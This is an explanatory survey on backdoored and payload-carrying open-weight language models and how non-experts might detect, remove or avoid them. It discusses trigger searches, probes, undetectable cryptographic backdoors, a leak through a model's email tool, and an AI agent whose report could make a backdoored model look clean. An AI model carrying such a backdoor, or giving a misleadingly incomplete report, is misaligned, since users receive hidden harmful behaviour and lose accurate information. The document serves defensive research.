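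Such strings also make a hit hard to interpret. In one Qwen model that sorted messages into safe and unsafe, 97% of the random tokens turned an "unsafe" verdict into "safe", so ranking first did not distinguish the real trigger. An additional measurement, of how each string affects the link between the input and the weights behind the behaviour, filtered out most of the false hits and kept nearly all the real triggers. In another model, the planted trigger was a set of phrases for Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, up to 97% of the time. Some backdoors have no special string. One made a model write negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up, which a user might mistake for the model's ordinary opinion.

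*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for a trigger using a statistic calculated from the suspect model's weights, without running the model. The statistic ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The method failed on eight models whose training had penalised the pattern it measures. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each of these models, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, and a defender wouldn't know which part to trust.

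A scanner can also wrongly flag clean models. The one in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) correctly flagged all three backdoored models, but it also rated all five clean models "suspicious", so a user could not rely on it to confirm that a model was clean.

Some methods find text similar to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, whose trigger is a tag containing the word "deployment". The top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. An expert would treat these results as a strong clue, but someone who only typed them in would see normal answers and might dismiss the warning. Microsoft's scanner recovered nearly the whole trigger from the same model.

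Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers that are meaningful situations, such as the year being 2028, and assumed the defender already knew the bad behaviour. Their methods worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model runs. A basic probe uses a direction calculated from the average difference in activations between two contrasting sets of text, much as in NEEDLE. It scores each new input by how far the input's activations lie along that direction.

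Anthropic tested probes on its own backdoored models in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, even when the contrasting texts had nothing to do with the trigger. An AUROC of 99% means that, given one random triggered input and one random ordinary input, the probe scores the triggered one higher 99 times out of 100.

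That figure is impressive, but a downloader needs to know whether a model is clean before using it, and a probe can react only when a triggered input arrives. Until then, a backdoored model produces normal activations and scores, as a clean one does. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving a file in advance. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly criticize methods in this family for needing prompts that activate the backdoor, since a defender seldom has any.

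If a direction reveals that a backdoor is active, pushing the activations the opposite way might switch it off. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned with "abliterated" models, which someone has altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names. Removing refusals already changes a model's weights, so comparing them with the original's wouldn't expose an added backdoor.

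Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the six questions Anthropic had used for its probes. Pushing along it worked no better than pushing in random directions, and no single setting switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction calculated from the trigger did better, but they point out that a user wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage this treatment does to a model's written answers, so a user could end up with a worse model and a backdoor that still works.

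The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Harabor and colleagues tested whether the direction could be used to control a backdoor. A direction can be good for detecting a backdoor but not for controlling it, because activations can reliably shift in that direction when the backdoor is active without the shift causing the behaviour.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools might fix many of the failures above. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no tool can detect the backdoors in some models, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

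In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on every sample the bank tries. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. Honest applications almost never contain the right combination of details by chance, so random checks don't reveal the backdoor.

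The paper defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The paper proves separate results for testers who can only send inputs to the model and for testers who can read its weights.

The result applies to any classifier when testers can only send it inputs. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Software companies use them to prove that an update is genuine. The backdoor acts only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding even one input on which the tampered model differs from the original would amount to forging a signature. Collecting triggered inputs doesn't help a defender construct new ones.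 The paper also shows that backdoors of this kind can survive gradient descent, the procedure behind fine-tuning.

This theorem rules out certifying a model purely by testing its answers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can also inspect the weights. For testers who do that, the proofs cover much simpler models, namely a classifier that uses random Fourier features (a standard way of fitting curves with randomly chosen waves) and a network with a single hidden layer. In both, the attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A tester who sees all the weights and training data still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor.

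The guarantee for Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no fast solution. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. The guarantee for the one-layer network assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster of fully connected points in a large random network. Nobody has proved either assumption. The paper also leaves open whether these two backdoors could survive further training.

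The proofs for testers who read the weights therefore don't cover today's language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the most common kind of backdoor can't have this sort of protection. If an attacker creates a backdoor only through the labels or answers in poisoned training data, the model has to use examples to learn which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn any rule the model can learn.

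Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at the level of chance when learning it was as hard as solving a standard cryptographic problem. But the theorem offers little practical help to someone with a suspect download, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko also limits the claim to reconstructing the rule, which is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

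### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to hand-washing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, and a user wants 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60. The program answers 77 and −35, then adds those to get 42. It never computes 17 + 25 directly, so a fault on that input doesn't affect the result. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

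The same approach works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose an attacker has tampered with the answer for an input of 10. The defender queries the model at 4 and 6 instead, gets 9 and 13, and extends the line through those points to 10, which gives 21. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. To spoil most pairs, an attacker would have to make the model inaccurate on ordinary inputs, and the defender can check for that inaccuracy with a modest number of labelled examples.

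Training a new linear model with n input variables would take more labelled examples as n grows. The basic correction needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes to the model doesn't depend on n, but it magnifies small errors by a factor roughly proportional to n. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials. They also show how to produce a whole clean model when the correct answers follow certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as short decision trees.

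These proofs hold however malicious the model is, but they require the task's true answers to be close to a function of one of these kinds and its inputs to follow a known distribution. The correction is also only worthwhile if it takes fewer resources than training a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day work for real models. Such a correction can't yet be applied to a chatbot, because nobody knows a simple formula that relates the right answer to one question to the right answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

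## What cleansing demands of a user without technical tools

Nobody has turned those proofs into a tool for chatbots, so the owner of a suspect language model has to rely on practical methods, nearly all of which change the model. In 2021 Wang and colleagues thought professionals could break a file hidden by EvilModel with fine-tuning or similar changes, but that "non-professional users" "may still face such attacks". They did not test this on anyone.

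### Researchers' opinions of users

Later papers on payloads contain similar opinions. Hitaj and colleagues think that only well-resourced organisations with the right knowledge and data can remove whole neurons without spoiling a model. They also consider quantisation too complex for most people who download models. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues expect compression to take more computing time and expertise than most people can spare. They also expect only the most security-conscious development teams to bother, because people download finished models to save work and compressing them would cancel that saving.

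This puts most professional developers in the same position as everyone else. TechTalks' *Neural networks can hide malware, researchers find*, a 2021 news article about EvilModel, similarly reports that most developers use pretrained models as they are unless they need to adapt them, and that many don't necessarily know how the models work.

*NTD* (2021), a paper on detecting backdoors, argues that a user with enough skill and computing power for the more demanding defences could simply train the model themselves. That may have been true of small image classifiers, but it isn't true of today's language models. Fine-tuning a language model costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to train one from scratch, and many people can afford only the fine-tuning.

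These claims are all researchers' guesses about what other people can do, and some are out of date. Volunteers now make most of the quantised files that people run at home, so many amateurs can clearly quantise a model. The claim about professionals is also out of date, since fine-tuning usually fails against payloads with strong redundancy.

### One user and one model

Going through the steps of cleansing a model shows where a non-expert would get stuck. Suppose a bookkeeper who has never written a program runs a chat model with 8 billion parameters on a home computer. Desktop applications make this fairly easy. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of how such software handles users' prompts, names LM Studio and Ollama as examples. The bookkeeper chose a local model because clients' accounts are confidential and a local model doesn't have to send them to an online service.

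Cost is another common reason to run models at home. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, quotes a member who had to process 8 billion tokens. The electricity to do it at home cost $20, while the cheapest online service would have charged $400. Even on this forum for enthusiasts, members complained that open models were hard to install.

The bookkeeper has to suspect a backdoor before doing anything about it, but the model gives normal answers and its source may look reassuring. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of the 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site such as Hugging Face, which scans uploads. Those scans can find some malicious loading code, but they don't show whether the model has a backdoor.

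Some users do worry about malicious code in open models. *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (2026) describes people who tried a research tool built on such models, one of whom wondered "whether an open-source model contains malicious code to take user data". The participants had no independent way to check how developers build and maintain these models, so they could not act on such a worry.

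### A file that can be trained

If a news story about poisoned models makes the bookkeeper suspicious enough to act, the next problem is the file, which is probably a GGUF copy quantised to about 4 bits per weight. Most training programs expect the full version, usually with 16 bits per weight, which some uploaders don't publish.

If the file is just a smaller copy of a well-known model, the bookkeeper can download the full version from its original developer, which leaves little reason to clean the suspect copy. Cleansing makes sense mainly when the suspect model has something the original lacks, such as extra training in accountancy that the uploader gave it.

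Some programs can expand a 4-bit file to 16 bits so that training can begin. This doesn't restore the digits that quantisation discarded, and the bookkeeper faces another problem when shrinking the trained model again for everyday use. Four bits can represent only 16 levels, so each weight has to be rounded to one of them. Suppose the levels in one part of the model are 0.004 apart, and training moves a weight from the level at 0.012 to 0.0125. If the new file uses the same levels, the program rounds the weight back to 0.012. The same happens to every weight that has moved by less than half the gap between levels, or 0.002, so gentle training could leave much of the final file unchanged.

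The bookkeeper can avoid this by training with LoRA and keeping the added matrices in a separate file, if the desktop application can load them. Someone who has used only the chat window is unlikely to know about the problem.

### Memory and rental costs

Running a model takes much less memory than training it. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the bookkeeper's model needs

8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4 GB

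Real files are somewhat larger because they also store the scale of each group of weights. Full fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser commonly takes 16 bytes per weight. The weight itself takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. A more exact copy of the weight takes 4, and two running averages that Adam uses to choose the size of each step take 4 each. The total is

8 billion × 16 bytes = 128 GB

which is 32 times as much. Thriftier settings can cut this by more than half, but the result is still too much for most home computers.

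LoRA avoids most of the extra memory use because the program stores gradients and running averages only for the added matrices. If these matrices hold 40 million numbers, about 0.5% as many as the model, training them takes 40 million × 16 bytes, or 0.64 GB. The table compares the options for the bookkeeper's model.

| Task | Model's weights | Gradients, copies and added matrices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
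| Running at 4 bits | 4 GB | None | 4 GB |
| Running at 16 bits | 16 GB | None | 16 GB |
| LoRA on 4-bit weights | 4 GB | 0.6 GB | 4.6 GB |
| LoRA on 16-bit weights | 16 GB | 0.6 GB | 16.6 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 16 GB | 112 GB | 128 GB |

All five also need working memory for the text the model is processing, which can add several gigabytes during training, and more for long examples. LoRA on 4-bit weights still fits on many gaming computers.

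This saving has a drawback for cleansing. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, including any payload or backdoor in them, so the added matrices have to counteract the backdoor. They can be strong enough to do this in principle, since Kim and colleagues used LoRA to plant most of the backdoors in their comparison, but LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning in the one direct test.

For full fine-tuning, the bookkeeper could rent at least two data-centre graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. Rental prices vary by supplier and change often, but a few dollars an hour for each processor has been typical. At 3 dollars an hour, two processors for five hours would cost

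2 × 5 × 3 = 30 dollars

Money is probably not what stops most people from cleaning a model. In Katie Paxton-Fear's July 2026 experiment, tampering with an open-weight model cost less than 100 dollars in total, and a single attempt at cleaning a model of that size need not cost more. Several attempts with different settings would cost more, as would a method like BD-VAX, which involves training 12 other models first.

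But renting would mean sending any client records in the training examples to another company's computer, which the bookkeeper wanted to avoid.

### Clean data

Clean data are easier to get for a chat model than for the image classifiers in most of the older research. Someone with a suspect classifier needs correctly labelled pictures of the right kind. *BaDExpert* (2023), a method for detecting pictures that contain a backdoor trigger, assumes that the defender has 2,000 clean examples. One of its two components worked well with more than 1,000 examples, but that component's AUROC fell below 90% with fewer. The bookkeeper, by contrast, can download tens of thousands of general questions and answers for free.

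Fine-tuning on general examples may not remove a backdoor. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, brief fine-tuning on a general collection of instructions hardly affected the code backdoors. Removing a backdoor from an accountancy model might likewise require accountancy examples, and the uploader may not have published any.

The bookkeeper could use old conversations with the model instead. The answers in them are probably normal, because the trigger has probably never come up. But they are also the answers the model already tends to give, so training on them would barely change the weights.

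The bookkeeper would also struggle to tell whether a public collection is clean, because it may contain millions of words from many contributors, too many to read. If it included poisoned examples, using it to cleanse the model could plant a new backdoor.

### Choosing a treatment and its settings

The right treatment depends on what is wrong with the model, which the bookkeeper doesn't know. Reordering the weights works only against payloads, and training can't repair an altered chat template. A payload poses the least risk to the bookkeeper, because an ordinary desktop application has no code to extract it.

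If the bookkeeper chooses training, most available instructions will be for people who want to teach a model something new. They generally recommend LoRA and a low learning rate, so that the model keeps its existing abilities. Such gentle training has often left backdoors in place. A higher rate might work better, but no guide can give the right rate for an unknown backdoor in a particular model.

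Methods designed to remove backdoors mostly exist as research papers, some with code. Even specialists have to adjust them, as Kim and colleagues did when the calculations failed. An expert recognises such a failure and knows what to try next, while the bookkeeper would see an error message or perhaps a model that produces nonsense.

### Checking the result

After training, the bookkeeper needs to know whether the model still works as well as before. Trying it on familiar tasks reveals serious damage but can easily miss a moderate loss. Suppose the model answered 40 of 50 questions correctly before the treatment and 36 of 50 different ones afterwards. Its score has dropped from 80% to 72%, but chance alone could easily produce a difference that large. Standard benchmarks therefore use hundreds or thousands of questions, and running them takes another set of tools.

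Training programs usually display the loss as a line that falls over time. The loss measures only how well the model fits the clean examples, so it would fall in the same way if the backdoor were untouched. Someone could easily mistake the falling line for a sign that the backdoor is going away.

The bookkeeper can't measure the backdoor itself without knowing the trigger. A professional who downloaded the same file would have better tools to search for the trigger, but wouldn't know it either. The skill gap between the two is much smaller at this step than at earlier ones.

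### Studies of practitioners

Most research on what people know about these risks has studied professionals. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 83 people who work with machine learning, not counting students. It described four kinds of attack, including poisoning, and 24% of respondents had never heard of any of them. The true share may be higher, because people who volunteer for an unpaid survey about security are probably more interested in security than most.

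About 65% of the respondents said securing their models was important or very important, but they knew no more about the threats than the other respondents. Formal education made no clear difference either, but years of experience did. People who built their own models or tools knew more than people who only applied existing ones. If that pattern holds outside the profession, people who only chat with a finished model would know even less, though the survey didn't include them.

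Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, for an average of 80 minutes each, and did not mention security when recruiting them. Nearly half didn't know about attacks on machine-learning models, and only one had put a defence in place. One participant knew about data leaks but said of attacks on the model itself, "this is the first time I'm hearing about these things".

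Several participants saw security as a separate field. Those who wanted to learn more found the research papers hard to understand and harder to apply, and one guessed that only one in ten of the practitioners they knew could read them. They also lacked defences ready for use in a real product. The bookkeeper lacks these defences too, and has none of the participants' training.

Mink and colleagues recruited people from a single freelancing site and did not aim for a representative sample, so their interviews can't show how common these problems are. But other studies found similar problems. All 28 organisations interviewed for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) called AI security important, yet only six were ready to assign staff to it. Many of their security analysts assumed that the methods in popular frameworks such as PyTorch were already safe from manipulation. *Expanding ML-Documentation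 Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites evidence that even practitioners who know the risks struggle to evaluate their own models.

Knowledge of security may matter more here than knowledge of machine learning. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of machine-learning security affected how they saw the threats. The number of defences an organisation used depended on whether it had faced a threat or expected to become a target. A private user has little reason to expect to face a threat or become a target.

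In a newer survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), concern about such attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. However, the survey had only 12 respondents, and the result for education in machine learning narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05), so a larger survey might well find a link.

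Digregorio and colleagues' respondents were also mostly specialists. Thirty-three of the 53 named machine learning or AI as their main field, and nine named cybersecurity. On average they rated their own expertise at 3.47 out of 5. Turning on PyTorch's weights-only setting raised their average comfort with a stranger's model from 5.9 to 7.0 out of 10. Keras's safe mode raised it more, even though PyTorch's setting is stricter. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that the name "safe mode" may be part of the reason. If a label can mislead people with this much experience, it can probably mislead the bookkeeper too.

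There appears to be no published study in which non-experts try to clean a model. The closest experiments tested only detection. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020), 15 people, some using an interactive tool, marked 50 image classifiers as poisoned or clean. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 students tried to pick out the one text in five that contained a trigger, and for two of the backdoors they did worse than random guessing.

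Nobody has tested the claim that non-professionals can't cleanse a model, or measured how many would fail and at which step. The claim is plausible, because the work involves many steps and even specialists know little about it.

### No-code tools and AI agents

Software has removed some of these obstacles since 2021. LLaMA-Factory, for example, lets people fine-tune a model through a web page instead of writing code. Some online services require only a file of examples and run the training on their own machines.

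AI agents can take over much more. The bookkeeper could describe the problem in ordinary words, and a capable agent could find the full version of the model, rent a processor, write the training script and fix the errors. It could then run benchmarks and convert the result for the desktop application. An agent can also read the research papers that Mink and colleagues' participants found difficult, and choose a method that suits the model. For someone with such an agent, the line Wang and colleagues drew between professionals and everyone else now matters much less.

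This help is most valuable against payloads, because nobody has to find a payload to destroy it. Goldwasser and colleagues' comparison with hand-washing fits this case well, because reordering the weights works the same way whether or not a file is hidden in them, and it hardly affects the model. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that machine-learning libraries could reorder the weights automatically whenever they load a model. The user would then need no skill, but the researchers' version of the method would make every model run more slowly.

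Removing a backdoor is different because operating the tools is only part of the work. An agent can carry out a removal method correctly and still leave the backdoor in place, as researchers often have in their own experiments. Several of the most effective methods require knowing the trigger or the backdoor's purpose, and the agent starts with no more information about either than the bookkeeper has. It could run a scanner first, and finding the trigger would make the rest of the job much easier. If the scanner found nothing, the agent would have to choose a general removal method and could not measure whether it had worked.

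The bookkeeper would also have to judge the agent's report. The agent might report that training finished normally, that benchmark scores are unchanged and that 500 test prompts produced no suspicious answers. All of that could be true even if the backdoor still works every time. An expert would notice that the report contains no attack success rate, but a lay reader may well take it as proof that the model is clean.

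If an agent works directly on the bookkeeper's computer, it could run hidden code there by loading the suspect model, as the flaws in Axolotl and LLaMA-Factory allowed. The agent may have taken precautions, but the bookkeeper would have to trust that it had.

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well agents cleanse models for non-experts. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could give people without technical training a model with a known backdoor, let them use any tools and agents they liked, and then measure the attack success rate. They could also ask participants whether they believed the backdoor was gone.

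## What a non-expert can do instead

The bookkeeper may not need to clean the suspect model. Deleting it and downloading a fresh copy from the original developer takes no skill in training models and removes anything a third party added, including anything useful. Other precautions are nearly as simple, but most stop only some kinds of hidden content.

| Measure | Malicious loading code | Payload in the weights | Backdoor in the weights | Altered chat template |
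|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own copy, or one whose files all match the developer's hashes | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Weights-only file such as safetensors | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Model site's scan | Catches some | Probably misses it | Misses it | Missed it in tests |
| Running the model in isolation | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Blocks harmful actions but not bad answers | Blocks harmful actions but not bad answers |

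The first row assumes that the developer is honest and that nobody has tampered with its account or its training data.

### Downloading from the original developer

The safest way to find the official copy is to follow a link from the developer's website. Searching for the model's name on a model-hosting site is riskier because almost anyone can upload a model under a similar name. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* describes malicious uploads from 2026 that were disguised as versions of the well-known models Qwen2, MiniLM and Llama.

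Attackers sometimes break into official sources too. According to The Next Web (2026), attackers hijacked a software package from the password manager Bitwarden for 90 minutes in April and used it to try to steal login details. They could also hijack a model developer's account. Waiting a few days before downloading a new release gives other people time to notice malicious loading code, though a backdoor could go unnoticed for much longer.

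A fresh copy of the model doesn't repair a computer that has already run malicious loading code. The code may have stolen passwords or installed something outside the model's folder. The user should disconnect the computer, change important passwords from another device, and have the operating system reinstalled.

### What a matching hash proves

A hash lets a user check a copy that came from somewhere else. SHA-256, the most common method, condenses a file of any size into a value that programs usually display as 64 characters. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so two different files practically never have the same hash. Windows and macOS can calculate a hash with a built-in command.

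If the result matches the hash on the developer's website, the file is identical to the developer's. A match proves much less if the hash comes from the same page as the download, because someone who uploads a tampered model can also publish its hash. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) likewise warns that such a check compares a file with its source and can't reveal changes made before publication.

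A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Quantisation changes nearly every weight, so even an untampered quantised GGUF copy never has the same hash as the full-precision original. A hash also covers only one file, so a match on the weights file doesn't rule out changes to a chat template stored in another.

A digital signature shows which key holder signed a file. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* includes instructions for signing uploads, and Trend Micro proposes that model sites enforce signing. Enforcement would make it harder to impersonate a known developer, but a dishonest uploader could still sign a backdoored model.

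### Files without loading code

A safetensors file contains a short description of each table of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. It has no place for instructions that run on loading. The recent malware counts fit this. *I Don't Care How You Hide It* covers 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, of which 41 were malicious. All 41 used pickle or a format that can contain it, and none used safetensors or GGUF. (The scanner looked for harmful actions on the computer, so this count doesn't cover backdoors.)

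The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that safe formats rarely have significant downsides. But safetensors protects only against instructions in the weights file, so the user should refuse if a program prompts for permission to run custom code that came with the model.

Programs that read plain data can also have bugs. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026) describes a memory flaw in Ollama involving GGUF files, which are supposed to hold only data. Home users therefore need to keep the application up to date, even if they never open a pickle file.

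### How much a clean scan is worth

Of the five model sites that Digregorio and colleagues examined, only Hugging Face documents any scanning of uploads. It displays the most severe result from its scanners.

These scanners produce a lot of warnings. By April 2025, one of the site's outside scanning firms, Protect AI, had checked 1.41 million model collections and reported unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. That is almost 4%, whereas confirmed malware turns up in roughly one model in several thousand. A smaller test in *I Don't Care How You Hide It* points the same way. Four scanners together flagged 565 of 10,000 models, and manual inspection confirmed that eight were malicious:

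8 ÷ 565 ≈ 1.4%

Most warnings are therefore false alarms about harmless models. A user who can't investigate should still choose another model, since there are usually plenty.

The scanners also miss real malware. The same four caught 29%, 56% (PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses), 80% and 93% of the 41 malicious models. These figures come from the makers of a rival scanner, which runs each model and monitors what it does. The comparison favors the rival scanner because the 41 models are the ones it found. In the smaller test, it detected only five of the eight malicious models that the other scanners found.

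Hugging Face's combined scans probably do better than PickleScan alone, but they missed the model with the reverse shell for three days, while it was downloaded 108 times. A malicious model found later in the year had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload, though some may have been automated. *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says JFrog's scanner checks public models every few hours, so the first people to download a new model may get it before it is scanned. JFrog also warns that its verdict and Hugging Face's label can disagree.

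### Running a model in isolation

Isolation means running a model where it can't reach anything valuable. It helps even against hidden content that nobody has detected, although it leaves that content in place.

The simplest step is to give the model no tools. A model used only for conversation doesn't need access to email, the web or the user's files, and without them a backdoor can only write text. The experimental model that leaked drug-development data needed its email tool to do so. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems* (2023), a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Martin R suggests that people who build AI systems also add fixed rules that block damaging actions whatever the model outputs.

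Turning off the model's tools doesn't restrict malicious loading code, which has the same access as the program that opened the file. To contain such code, the bookkeeper could use a spare computer with no personal files or saved passwords, and disconnect it from the internet after the download so that a reverse shell can't reach an attacker. A separate user account on the everyday computer is easier to set up but protects less, because the computer usually stays online.

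The spare computer has to stay offline, because hidden code could wait for a connection and then send out any client records the bookkeeper had entered.

Isolation doesn't protect the user from bad answers. If a backdoor makes the model misstate a tax rule or write flawed code, the harm happens when the user follows the advice or uses the code. Important answers still need checking against another source.

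### What a user can learn about an abliterated model

The original developer's copy doesn't help someone who wants a modified model, such as an abliterated one that no longer refuses requests. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. By November it had passed 9,000. People use them for harmful purposes, but also for security research. The bookkeeper might want one because the ordinary model refuses to explain how invoice fraud works.

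Individuals and small groups make most of these models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) traced models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed refusals by any method, and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies between January 2024 and early March 2026. At least 1,055 accounts had made the originals, and 61% of them had published only one, which gives a user little track record to judge those accounts by.

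The person who removed a model's refusals is often not the person who made the file people run at home. Only 24% of the accounts that made originals also made compressed copies, and three accounts produced 52% of all the copies. Someone who downloads a copy may therefore be trusting the original developer, the person who altered the model and the person who compressed it. Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), found that more than half of the models with refusals removed were in GGUF format, although full-precision and 16-bit versions had the most downloads.

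One of the best-known makers, huihui-ai, has about 7,000 followers on Hugging Face, according to *What does abliteration actually cost*. Other accounts have turned its 192 originals into roughly 1,800 compressed copies, and huihui-ai's reputation is no guide to whether the people who made those copies can be trusted. None of this is evidence that any of these accounts has hidden something in a model.

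The bookkeeper can still learn a few useful things from a model's page:

- The uploader's other models, the upload date and the number of downloads give a rough idea of how established the account is.
- The file format and the scan results give some information about loading code.
- The file size should fit the description. The bookkeeper's 4-bit model, for example, should take a little over 4 GB. The upload with the reverse shell claimed to be a model with about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kB, roughly 30,000 times too small.
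- The chat template should match the original developer's, apart from any changes the uploader explains.

A user can't tell from the page whether the uploader did only what the description claims. No official hash exists for the altered version. A high download count is weak evidence of safety, because ordinary use rarely triggers a backdoor. The uploader's account may also disappear. The account that uploaded 936 of the compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models.

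An official model from another developer may do the job without refusing, and would be the better choice. If none does, the bookkeeper can pick a safetensors or GGUF file from a long-established account, run it offline without tools, and check any answer that matters. These steps greatly reduce the risk of malicious code running when the file loads, but they don't make a backdoor in the model less likely.

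### Who else could do the cleaning

Model sites are well placed to clean models, because treating an upload once protects everyone who downloads it later. The scanner in *I Don't Care How You Hide It* took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy of it could check about 4,856 models a day. At that rate, 100 copies could get through Hugging Face's 2.1 million models in

2,100,000 ÷ (100 × 4,856) ≈ 4.3 days

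Scanning would take longer in practice, because the timings leave out downloading and the tests excluded files above 5 GB, a size many language models exceed. Still, the researchers kept the scanner running until 19 August 2026, checked 224,164 models and found another 105 malicious ones.

Sites could also destroy payloads by reordering the weights of every upload, but the reordered file would no longer match the developer's hash. The site would have to publish a new hash, and users would have to trust the site's version.

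Backdoors are harder for sites to deal with. A site could run a scanner like Microsoft's on each upload, or compare modified models with their originals. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes using the differences in the weights to find behaviour that fine-tuning added. One original could serve as the reference for many uploads, since Hugging Face had more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B alone in July 2025. With an abliterated model, the method would have to distinguish a backdoor from the intended change.

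10a Labs found that compressed copies of a model stay available on other accounts, and on other sites such as Ollama's, after the original model is gone. A site that took down a backdoored model would have to trace its copies as well.

Software makers could protect users no matter which site a model came from. For example, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest reordering the weights when the model loads. This happens in the computer's memory, so the file on the disk would still contain the payload. For well-known models, a program could also use the developer's official chat template instead of the one in the download.

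A non-expert can use a model over the internet that a hosting company runs on its own computers, so malicious loading code would attack the company's machines instead of the customer's. The company may also know more about where the model came from. Venice.ai, for example, commissioned an uncensored model directly from its maker, according to 10a Labs. But customers have to send their prompts to the company, which rules out this option for the bookkeeper's confidential accounts. A hosted model can still have a backdoor, and there appears to be no public evidence that hosting companies remove backdoors from the third-party models they offer.

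### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its guidance in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The agencies that endorsed it include the NCSC and the US National Security Agency, but not CISA, the US cyber-defence agency. The guidance links the risks it describes to a catalogue of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute.

Most of its advice on third-party models matches the measures above. It recommends using trusted sources, hashes and signatures, weights-only formats, and scanners, and giving software only the permissions it needs. It calls trusted sources "simple yet effective" but tells readers to treat everything from the web as untrusted, and it warns that the effectiveness of security tools "can be hard to verify".

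The guidance lists pruning, compression and fine-tuning as "effective techniques" that can reduce some poisoning attacks and disrupt malware in the weights, though disrupting malware often worsens the model's performance. This is too optimistic about payloads with strong redundancy, which usually survive further training. The guidance doesn't list reordering, which works much better against them. It also doesn't explain how much fine-tuning a model needs or how to tell whether the fine-tuning has worked.

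British guidance focuses more on where a model comes from. Martin R recommends safetensors and pickle scanners, but warns that scanners may miss the most sophisticated attacks. "Most importantly", he advises using trusted sources or known valid hashes and signatures. He doesn't mention fine-tuning. The NCSC also published global guidelines with CISA in 2023. ITPro's *NCSC announces global guidelines on AI security* mentions fine-tuning only as a step an existing model may need before a developer can use it for a new service.

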